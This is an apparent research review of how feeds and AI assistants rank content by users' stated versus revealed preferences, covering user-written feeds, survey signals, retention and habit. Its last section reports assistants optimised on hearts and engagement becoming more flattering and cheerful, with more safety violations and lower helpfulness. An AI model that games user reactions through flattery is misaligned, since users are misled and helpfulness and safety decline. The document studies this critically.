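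Another reply is that engagement-based feeds aren't neutral either. The company chooses the weights, and Epstein and colleagues found that the resulting feed on X can conflict with users' own values. This is a good answer to the objection that researchers are interfering with a feed that simply gives people what they want, but it doesn't show that the researchers' goal is better or that they have any more right than the company to choose it.

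Brady tries to avoid the problem by aiming for a representative feed. "We're not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself," he told Kellogg Insight. But his team's formula ranks toxic political posts lower and constructive ones higher, which is a decision about content. In the paper's peer review file, a referee raised this about the original plan and suggested that "depolarizing" would describe the feed better than "representative". The chronological feed also matched the overall mix of posts on Bluesky more closely than the diversified feed did, so it would have been the better choice if representativeness were the only goal.

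*Diverse Approval* has a stronger answer, because its standard is what people in both parties would value. In practice, a language model predicted what average Republicans and Democrats would think, and the researchers didn't systematically check its predictions against real people's opinions. A platform could instead use ratings from users on both sides. Individual users might still object to giving their opponents a say in what they see.

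The objection is much weaker if people can choose the feed themselves. Brady and colleagues told participants they could keep their assigned feed after the study, and the number who did would be good evidence of whether they wanted it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them. Feeds that users write for themselves give them even more choice. But people who most dislike the other party may be the least likely to choose a feed that would soften their views, so a voluntary version could reduce polarization even less than these experiments did.

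## Feeds that users write or adjust themselves

In the experiments on Bluesky, Facebook, X and Reddit, researchers decided what each feed was for. By late 2026, YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, X and Bluesky all let users decide this for themselves, at least in part. A request such as "less football" seems to be the clearest evidence of a stated preference that a company could collect, but people may not use the control, they may not be able to say what they want, or the system may not do what they ask.

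### From a button to a written request

A button on a post is the feed control that takes the least effort to use. YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and X each have some version of "not interested", and Bluesky has "show less". The platform then has to infer whether the user objected to the topic, the author or the tone.

Topic settings require a little more thought from users. On TikTok, users can turn more than ten subjects, such as travel and sports, up or down (TikTok, 2025). The settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely", so someone who never wants to see sports may still see some. In November, TikTok (2025) said it would test a similar setting for AI-generated videos. Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, lists topics inferred from the user's activity, and the user then corrects the list. Social Media Today reports that it began as a test on short videos in October 2025, reached the Explore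 page in April 2026 and then expanded to the main feed. X lets users snooze a topic for 24 hours. According to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026), paying subscribers can also add separate timelines on more than 75 topics.

Users can also choose a feed that somebody else has made, which is central to how Bluesky works. They can pin a custom feed beside the standard ones and swipe between them. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduce a custom feed called MySky, which shows users how it ranks posts and lets them change the ranking. Jonathan Stray, who worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, helped make it.

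Describing a feed in plain language takes the most effort, because the user starts with an empty box. YouTube's experimental "Your custom feed", available in English in the United States, builds a feed from a typed description. In an example from heise online's *YouTube*, the user asks for something different from their normal feed. Facebook introduced written prompts in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Meta's *User Control* also lists "Dear Algo", which lets people on Threads, the company's text app, write what they want more or less of. Elon Musk promised something similar for X, but in June 2026 the company had only prototypes. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) describes one that turned a typed request into a set of topic sliders.

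### How a written wish becomes a feed

The companies say little about what happens to a request after a user types it. A research tool for Bluesky shows one way to do it. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, split the work into four steps:

1. The user describes the feed, for example "new research on quantum computing, no outrage". A language model suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, along with rules about what to include and what to limit. The user can edit all of these.
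2. The software collects posts from the past four days, up to 100 from each source, and then looks for new ones every half hour.
3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules. Posts that the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts to show less often get 1 or 2, and a score of 0 removes the post.
4. The software ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and the user chooses how much each one counts.

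The last step ranks the posts on each criterion, awards points by position, and adds up the weighted points. Suppose a cycling feed has three posts left: yesterday's full race report, a passing mention of the race from a minute ago, and a popular joke from this morning. The report gets 3 points for relevance, 1 for recency and 2 for popularity. The mention gets 1, 3 and 1. If relevance counts for 0.7, recency for 0.2 and popularity for 0.1 (invented weights), the report ranks first with 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.5. If the user swaps the first two weights, the passing mention ranks first with 2.4.

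Bonsai measures popularity as likes plus three times reposts plus two times replies. So a feed built from a user's written preferences can still contain engagement weights that a developer picked, although the user decides how much popularity matters overall.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for an average of about 12 days in the summer of 2025. They built 36 feeds between them. More than half combined several topics, and 15 included instructions to remove or reduce something, such as posts about the United States or "outrage-farming".

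Participants especially liked that Bonsai could show them some of a person's posts without the rest. One participant followed an academic who also posted constantly about football, and had tried blocking football words with limited success. Another said that Bonsai showed them researchers' posts about their work but not about politics.

They also liked that their behaviour no longer shaped the feed. One participant said they could like or reply to a post without worrying that they were asking for more of the same. Another admitted to following some academics because they would be a bad member of the community if they didn't. Follows and likes are partly social gestures, so a platform that treats them purely as preferences will misread some of them. Two participants, however, thought their clicks and likes already gave them good feeds on other platforms.

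### Why most people leave the controls alone

Outside research studies, few people adjust how their feeds are ranked. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where most platforms said that at most a few percent of users used ranking controls other than following accounts. According to research on Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed.

The people who didn't use the controls were not necessarily content. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn on a setting to do it, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The default changed the result almost fifty-fold, much as it did with retirement plans, so neither number measures how many people want to see like counts. One platform at the workshop also increased use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

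Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* argues that people do use intuitive controls. It cites CTRL-Rec, a 2025 study in which people who typed requests reported more satisfaction and control than people who had only menus or sliders. This is a good reason to offer written requests, but researchers ask study participants to try the tool, so the participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of how many other people would open it.

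Effort is part of the problem. Four of Bonsai's fifteen participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it was worth it. Five were satisfied early and saw little point in further changes. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one that worked better. One of these six went back to the ordinary Following feed after noticing that the posts they engaged with most came from accounts they already followed.

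People also forget that the controls exist. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that brings up the controls while people watch YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user might write that they want to see more science facts. If the extension can't determine whether a video about human culture counts, it prompts the user to decide. If the user dislikes a video after watching several like it, the extension may suggest avoiding that kind of video.

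The researchers gave Compass to eight people, and gave seven others a version in which they had to open a separate page to change anything. Participants, mostly young adults, used their version for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Both groups wrote about the same number of preferences, but Compass users refined theirs an average of 11.5 times each. The other group made one refinement in total, and one person forgot that the system was there. Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements without leaving the feed. The two groups rated their versions as equally easy to use, which suggests that Compass's interruptions weren't too annoying, at least over ten days.

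Choosing a ready-made feed takes much less effort. Greenwood and Garg run a Bluesky feed that shows posts about research papers from accounts the user follows. In *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026), they report that about 1,000 people a day used it between March and September 2025, without payment or advertising. About half the users hardly came back after the first week. The rest were using it almost as much after 16 weeks as in their second week.

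Paper Skygest shows its posts in date order. People assigned a chronological feed on Facebook in 2020 spent a fifth less time on the site, but hundreds of academics returned to Paper Skygest on most days of the week. They had chosen the feed, and it had filtered out everything except papers. The comparison is loose, because people who dislike such a feed never join or soon leave. Still, the academics' regular use is hard to reconcile with the claim that users simply hate date order.

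Few people use feedback buttons, but those who do provide useful information. At Facebook, negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. When the company used one of them, the X in the corner of a post, to help predict which posts people would dislike, users' "worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues say that such feedback can be as useful as likes and shares for predicting quality or survey answers. It is also biased, though, because some people report or block posts to hurt another account rather than to improve their own feed.

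### Wishes that are hard to put into words

People who do use the controls often can't express quite what they want with any of them. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan describe two studies of a Bluesky tool that combines several kinds of control. In the first, seven people spent about an hour building feeds with keyword and author filters, and with weights that moved matching posts up or down. They tended to use filters when they were certain and weights when their preference was a matter of degree. One participant used no filters for fear of missing something. Most filters that removed posts were reactions to something on the screen, as when a participant excluded "AI" and "GPT" after seeing posts about generative AI.

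In the second study, ten people compared three versions in one session of about 75 minutes. The simplest had buttons on each post. The middle one added keyword filters, written requests and a list of the preferences it had recorded. The fullest also matched topics by meaning, let people click on the part of a post they cared about, and showed them why a post had appeared.

The buttons recorded a judgement but not the reason for it. One person pressed "rarely show" on some posts because they couldn't read the language, and the software recorded a dislike of art and design. Keywords could miss relevant articles and match irrelevant ones. Someone who wanted opinion pieces pointed out that these rarely contain the word "op-ed", while a search for "opinion" would bring up anything that mentioned an opinion.

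With every control available, nine of the ten users used the buttons, and only four wrote a request. Six set the general direction with the broader controls and used the buttons to fine-tune it as they read. Seven expected to press buttons all the time but open the list of preferences only every week or two. One of them predicted that their quick taps would gradually make the feed worse and that they would use the list to fix it. Although a tap on "show more" is a stated preference, this user trusted such taps less than choices made with more time.

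No version let people ask for a good mix of posts. Six participants wanted more variety or balance, and one wanted their instructions deliberately ignored for about a tenth of the feed. The tweet-by-tweet survey on Twitter also gave people no way to ask for a good mix.

Four people found a version with fewer controls more demanding than one with more, often because they had to guess what had gone wrong and fix it. But the sessions were short, most participants came from science and technology, and everyone tried the simplest version first.

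Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this difficulty an "articulation gap" and tested whether an interview could close it. They asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like, using a blank box much like the one for an AI assistant's custom instructions. This first attempt served as the baseline. To create a second feed, a randomly assigned half wrote a new description after reading advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The other half answered a language model's questions about similar matters, one at a time.

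The software used each description to pick posts from a stored set of up to 20,000. Participants then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, shown side by side in random order, and said which feed they preferred.

| Preferred feed | After the interview | After written advice |
|---|---|---|
| The second feed | 48% | 33% |
| Neither | 23% | 37% |
| The baseline | 29% | 28% |

The advice made little difference, and many people in that group could hardly tell their two feeds apart. The interview helped more, and the gap between the two groups was statistically significant (P = 0.028). People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in its baseline, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, people would like about one more and dislike about one fewer.

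Some of the missing details were basic. One sports fan had asked for live scores and got a baseline feed that was mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues they meant, the fan named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

But the interview also produced stronger reactions in both directions. Almost the same share of people preferred the baseline in the two groups, but strong preferences for it were more common after an interview. Some people complained that the interview feed was repetitive. A detailed request also works only if enough posts can satisfy it. One Star Wars fan got fewer posts about Star Wars, probably because the extra requirements ruled out posts that would have been good enough.

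The interview also seems to have raised people's standards. Interviewed participants rated even the baseline posts lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made them think harder about what they wanted. If so, a company that asks its users detailed questions may get both better descriptions and more demanding users.

This appears to be the largest randomized test of self-written feeds so far, and it lasted a single session. The studies of Bonsai, Pilot and Compass each had 15 or fewer participants, and no one used any of these tools for more than 25 days. None of these studies can show whether people would keep using a feed they had written, or be glad of it a year later. Participants in the interview study may have recognized the feed that matched their detailed answers, which could have affected their ratings.

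People can also know what they want but be reluctant to write it down. One Bonsai user wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when others had to live through it. Another felt bad about writing rules for which news to see, even though they knew their clicks were already creating an echo chamber. In such cases, what people scroll past may reflect their preferences more accurately than what they write.

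### Requests that the system doesn't carry out

Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022 with volunteers who installed a browser extension. It concluded that the buttons had only a limited effect on later recommendations. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a case from a 2023 Panoptykon Foundation report, in which a Facebook user with health anxiety asked the platform more than 100 times to reduce distressing medical content but kept seeing it. Bonsai's participants had the same complaint about Twitter and Bluesky, and one had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky but still saw political posts.

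Newer controls may work better. A reporter who added snowboarding to Instagram's list of topics was surprised by how quickly the feed changed, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. This was one person's impression, and adding a hobby may be easier than removing a subject the user keeps stopping to look at.

A platform that learns mainly from behaviour has no obvious way to use a written request, so Barua and colleagues' tool, Compass, faked the behaviour. When fewer than 6% of someone's recent videos matched a "see more" request, Compass searched for suitable videos in a background tab, then watched and liked them so that YouTube would recommend similar ones. If that was too slow, it inserted videos directly. It deleted videos that the user wanted to avoid.

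With Compass, 49.3% of the videos in people's feeds matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% in the group using the other version. Most of this difference probably came from Compass's automatic steering rather than its questions. Compass ran background sessions more than three times as often as the other version, which ran them only when a user created a preference or pressed a button. Only Compass inserted videos. Its advantage also appeared from the first session, before people had much time to refine anything.

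Software that follows users' written instructions also makes mistakes. El Malki and colleagues had seven people check posts from 14 randomly chosen Bonsai feeds against the users' instructions. The raters judged 70% of the posts relevant and said 7% should have been excluded. Some requests were impossible to fulfill. One participant asked for people in their local area, but Bonsai had no location data and didn't notify the participant.

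A platform may sometimes have a good reason not to follow users' stated preferences. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, explained that the company hadn't launched its sliders because he doubted that people could express their preferences that way and that X could carry them out. He also asked whether someone who had opted out of news should still hear about an earthquake or a terrorist attack. Lawmakers are starting to limit how much companies can decide such matters alone. The European Union requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. A model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute would go further by requiring platforms to take all reasonable steps to follow users' stated preferences.

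Ignoring requests also discourages people from making them. One of Pilot's participants marked a post "rarely show" and then saw it again. They had pressed the button on the wrong post, but they said they would tolerate about two more failures before giving up. A company that sees few people using its controls may conclude that nobody wants them, when some users have tried them and stopped because nothing happened.

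## Survey answers, stated goals and long-run return as ranking signals

Few people change their feed settings, so a company that wants to rank by stated preferences has to guess what most of its users would say. It can survey a small group, train a model on their answers and use it to predict everyone else's. It can also measure longer-term behaviour by tracking whether people still use the service months later. The results of both methods sometimes contradict clicks and likes, although much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

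### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta and colleagues collected readers' actual and ideal preferences to train a recommender. The readers also rated how likely they were to read each of 52 articles now and to save it for later. The researchers used those two ratings for 42 of the articles to train models to predict a person's actual and ideal interest in the other ten.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave the same two ratings for the 42 articles, without being asked about their ideals. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each person. One group got the article that the models predicted they would most *actually* want to read, another got the one they would most *ideally* want to read, and the rest got one picked at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every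 measure.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose different articles. The last column gives the effect of using ideal preferences, in standard deviations. These values are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming the two groups were the same size.

| Outcome (1–7 scale unless marked) | Actual | Ideal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% | – |
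| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 SD |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | 0.37 SD |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | 0.20 SD |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | 0.32 SD |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | 0.09 SD |
| Would pay, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | 0.10 SD |

People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but felt better off for having read them. Paying and coming back matter most to a company's income, but the effects on people's intentions to do either were much smaller than the effect on feeling better off. Nobody actually paid anything, and in a pilot study almost half the participants said they would pay nothing for such a service.

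The choice in the first row also differed from a click on a feed. Participants had to read something, and the alternative to the recommended article was one drawn at random from a set of ten. Of the people with an "ideal" recommendation, 60% chose the random article. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article anyway, because comparing only the people who chose it would have mixed the article's effect with differences in who chose it.

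On a real feed, people get nothing from an article they don't open. If the lowest answer on the seven-point scale means no benefit, readers of the "actual" articles gained 2.20 points on average and readers of the "ideal" ones gained 2.91. If only the people who chose the article had read it, the average gain per person would have been 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the actual articles and 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for the ideal ones, which is nearly the same. This estimate is crude because it applies the average reaction to everyone, but it suggests that a feed built on ideals could lose most of its advantage if people scroll past its articles.

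The researchers also chose the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal interest. Even so, the two models would have recommended the same article to roughly four in ten participants. With ordinary posts, the models would probably agree more often.

One article in one session can't show whether people would keep opening an app full of finance tips. Evidence from Netflix suggests they might not. According to Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Their paper, *Human bias in algorithm design*, argues that algorithms should take more account of what people say they want, but that stated preferences can't fully replace behaviour because people often can't explain their own preferences.

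### How a few answers can rank everyone's feed

Platforms usually survey users about one post at a time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues were already using such surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one for Facebook's short videos. Each day, in some randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks users a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who responds, reduce them to yes or no, and train a small model to predict the chance of a yes for any user and any video. That prediction becomes one more term in the ranking score, which gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and lowers those with a poor one.

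The small model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions about the same user and video, so survey answers help determine how much each piece of behavioural evidence should count, rather than replacing it. If people often watch celebrity clips to the end but say the clips don't match their interests, the model can learn to discount watch time for such clips.

These predictions can be poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, though it could do better in some cases. At 0.2, the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2² = 0.04). If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the post with the higher prediction in a random pair would get the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

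A weak predictor is much more useful when there are thousands of posts to choose from. Suppose a feed shows only the 1% of posts with the highest predictions, which is about the share that X's software selects from its candidates. The predictions for those posts would average 2.67 SD above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2 between predictions and answers, the answers would average about 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 SD above their own mean. That would be a large improvement compared with Twitter's ranked timelines, whose tweets users wanted only 0.06 SD more than those in their chronological timelines.

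In practice the gain would be smaller. The survey prediction is one of many terms in the ranking score, and other software has already removed most of the bad candidates. Part of the correlation may also come from differences between people. If some users say yes to everything, a model can score well by identifying them, which doesn't help it rank any one person's posts. Even if a predictor this weak improves results on average, it can't be used to determine whether a particular person would be glad to see a particular post, so it would be a bad basis for hiding posts altogether.

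Meta's figures for its short videos look better. Accuracy rose from 59.5% with the company's previous rule of thumb to 71.5% with the survey model. But about 37 of every 100 videos that the survey model marked as matching someone's interests didn't match them, and the model missed about a third of the videos that did.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Participants also found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes *them* angry than when asked whether it would make *people* angry.

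A company can use its choice of survey question to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. If that's right, Facebook had decided what to demote before it asked anyone, and the survey gave it a more acceptable reason for doing so.

### Two tests that changed direction

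Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking formula with fewer *quality terms*, the parts of the score that rank content such as clickbait and pages full of ads lower. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months, and it then rose above that of a holdout group.

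Companies typically run an experiment for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change, according to Cunningham and colleagues. On that schedule, Facebook would probably have concluded that its quality terms were reducing activity, and YouTube might have cancelled its change.

An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose clickbait makes people view 0.5% more posts per visit but also puts a few people off, so that visits fall by 0.1% a month. After one month, total views are up by 0.4% (1.005 × 0.999 = 1.004). The gain is gone after five months, and after two years views are down by 1.9% (1.005 × 0.999²⁴ = 0.981). The monthly loss is too small to notice in a two-week test, but it accumulates, while the gain per visit stays the same.

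These verdicts changed without anyone being asked what they preferred. Clicking on a misleading headline and opening the app less often a year later are both revealed preferences, so the two results are weak evidence for stated preferences over revealed ones. They are better evidence that a company relying on behaviour should wait for long-term behaviour such as retention. Retention requires a person to decide repeatedly that the service is worth opening, when no particular headline is in front of them.

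How much to trust these accounts depends on their sources. The one-month Facebook result comes from a leaked internal document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later decline. The YouTube numbers come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, quoted in a book about setting business goals. He had an obvious interest in showing that the responsible decision was also good for the company.

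Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, also described the Facebook test in an interview for Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024). He said it is hard to convince colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. His account is useful testimony about how companies make decisions, but it doesn't independently confirm the result because he was speaking as a co-author of the workshop paper.

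The reversal also seems to depend on the kind of content. In a separate essay, *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham, the workshop paper's lead author, distinguishes low-quality posts from "sensitive" ones. Both get clicks, but clickbait, spam and scams drive people away, while nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan posts typically bring them back. Platforms that surveyed users about sensitive posts, hoping for a reason to demote them, were often disappointed by how positive the answers were. A company that wants less hate speech may therefore find that it does well on clicks, surveys and retention, and would have to justify demoting it by the harm to other people.

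Retention is also hard to use because by the time someone stops opening an app, they have seen thousands of posts, and the record doesn't identify which ones drove them away. Companies therefore look for earlier behaviour that tends to correlate with retention. Workshop participants thought the best guides were longer, more deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, and reported fewer clicks at first but higher retention later. It has since said that it measures satisfaction with surveys as well as likes, dislikes and "time well spent".

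### What platforms have published since 2025

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking improves retention. Several platforms had told them privately that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, and that other survey models were not. Companies have since published some results.

Meta tested its interest-matching model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, as expected from a model trained to predict those ratings. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, and Meta says retention improved, without giving a number. Khambatta and colleagues, however, found that clicks fell when they used ideal preferences. The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. Someone who reads every celebrity scandal could truthfully say that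 another one matches their interests, even if they would ideally be reading something else.

In *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta team (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, then tried to predict which users would come back the next day. A model using people's past activity and other data was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to this question raised that to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth users' time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

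The team then trained a model to predict any user's answer for any video, and used the predictions to adjust the ranking. A video got a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76. If the chance was below 0.38, the video got a penalty that grew as the chance fell. Videos in between kept their original scores, so the predictions affected scores only when the model was fairly confident. In a 14-day test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

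Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-run value for users. Facebook's test of fewer quality terms was still giving misleading results after a month, so two weeks is very little time to judge long-run effects. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) has the same limitation, since it reports gains in retention, watch time and survey satisfaction on a short-video platform after only seven days.

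Pinterest used behaviour instead of a survey. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes ranking posts partly by the chance that a user will save them and later return to them. The company reports better long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. Going back to a saved recipe is more deliberate than tapping on it once, so this fits what the workshop participants said.

The table compares how long each test ran and how its results became known.

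| Test | Latest result | Change in use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, fewer quality terms | 2 years | Up at 1 month, down at 2 years | Leaked document, then a journalist's book |
| YouTube, tabloid-style videos lowered | 3 months | Down at 3 weeks, later up | Executive quoted in a book |
| Several platforms, survey predictions | Not given | Some models went with higher retention | Workshop testimony |
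| Facebook Reels, interest survey | Not given | Engagement +5.2% | Company blog |
| Meta, "likely to return" survey | 14 days | Sessions +0.03% | Published paper by company staff |

The long tests are the hardest to check, and the well-documented survey test is short. None of the published survey results covers close to the two years Facebook needed to see the full effect of its quality terms. Companies also choose which results to publish, so a survey model that did not improve retention would be less likely to appear on an engineering blog.

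### Coming back out of habit

Jonathan Stray, who gave the interview with Iyer, said there is a "pretty good argument" that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it. But Morewedge and colleagues point out that smokers return to cigarettes every day, and most of them want to quit. If people also come back to feeds they would rather use less, retention has some of the same faults as clicks.

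Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested whether app use is habit-forming with about 2,000 American adults. They used an app to record time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use, which fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes less per day than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, for 12 minutes less. Using the apps evidently makes people want to use them more in the following weeks.

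The researchers also randomly offered some participants a way to set daily time limits that they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. Over twelve weeks, the offer reduced use by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People who simply enjoyed every minute of use would have no reason to set limits or give up money for them.

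The economists used a model of habit and self-control to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. This estimate is less certain than the measured 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants were also volunteers, studied early in the pandemic, and the surveys had guided them through setting limits to match their ideal screen time. Brookings (2026), a brief by the same economists, notes that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

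Retention is a weaker signal because of habit. A ranking that gets people to scroll more this month will bring some of them back next month out of habit alone, and a company could mistake this for satisfaction. Habit doesn't explain Facebook's reversal, though. Users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms were more active at first, so habit should have kept them ahead, but something put them off strongly enough that they ended up behind.

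The experiment also gives better evidence about how long people stay than about whether they return. Someone who would like to spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps may still want to open them every morning, and most participants chose to limit their use rather than delete the apps. A retention metric would count that person as a success both before and after the limit. Retention is reasonable evidence that people get some value from a service, but it can't show whether they wanted to spend the last hour of the evening on it.

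Asking people whether they will return doesn't solve this. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment underestimated their future use by only about 4%, and they correctly expected the payments to have a lasting effect. People can evidently foresee habits that they would like to break. When users tell Meta that they are very likely to come back for more videos like the last one, these results suggest that their prediction is a good one, but they haven't said that they want to come back.

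## Assistants trained or selected on users' reactions

Developers of AI assistants can use thumbs-up clicks, conversation length and return visits in two ways. They can train a model on these reactions, so that it writes more of what users responded well to. Or they can build several models without using this data, test them on users and release the one that gets the best reactions.

Training on users' reactions usually pushes a model much further than choosing among finished models does. Suppose people click thumbs-up slightly more often when an answer compliments them. A company that tests five finished models and keeps the most popular may end up with the most flattering of the five. Training can produce a model more flattering than any of them, because it rewards each small increase in flattery and then builds on the result. A launch decision uses the signal only once, while training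 in one Meta experiment took around 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, or about 1.3 million examples in all.

A dozen launches can still change a model a great deal if developers build each new set of candidates from the last winner. A company can also choose between replies instead of models, and can do this every time a user sends a message.

### Longer conversations and return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of reply selection on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot, which was left unchanged, wrote four possible replies to each message. A reward model trained on users' past behaviour scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

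The researchers compared three reward models over thirty days, each with a separate group of new users. One predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one. The third predicted whether the user would do both. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

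| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether people would keep talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real. It probably arises because users ask for another reply when they dislike the current one, whereas they can end a conversation for reasons unrelated to the reply.

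These are relative gains. If 10 in 100 new users would normally have returned on day 30 (an invented figure), a 30.3% gain would mean about 13 did. In other tests, with more training data and more replies to choose from, conversations became up to 70% longer. The paper's results warrant some caution because it was released with a few of them still marked "X%".

It also contains little evidence about whether people were glad to have come back. Users could rate replies from one to four stars, but 84% of ratings were already four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. When a chatbot plays their friend, people may return out of habit, as they do with other apps, or because they are lonely.

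### Hearts, thumbs and goodbyes

Researchers at Meta went further and trained an assistant directly on users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart.

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and satisfaction may lead users both to give hearts and to return. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the largest increase the researchers achieved, from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, would raise the odds by about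 0.02% (1.08^0.0028 = 1.0002). The researchers didn't report whether retention changed.

They trained three versions of the assistant, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by trained annotators, and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users, while separate tests measured helpfulness and safety.

| Outcome | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
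|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

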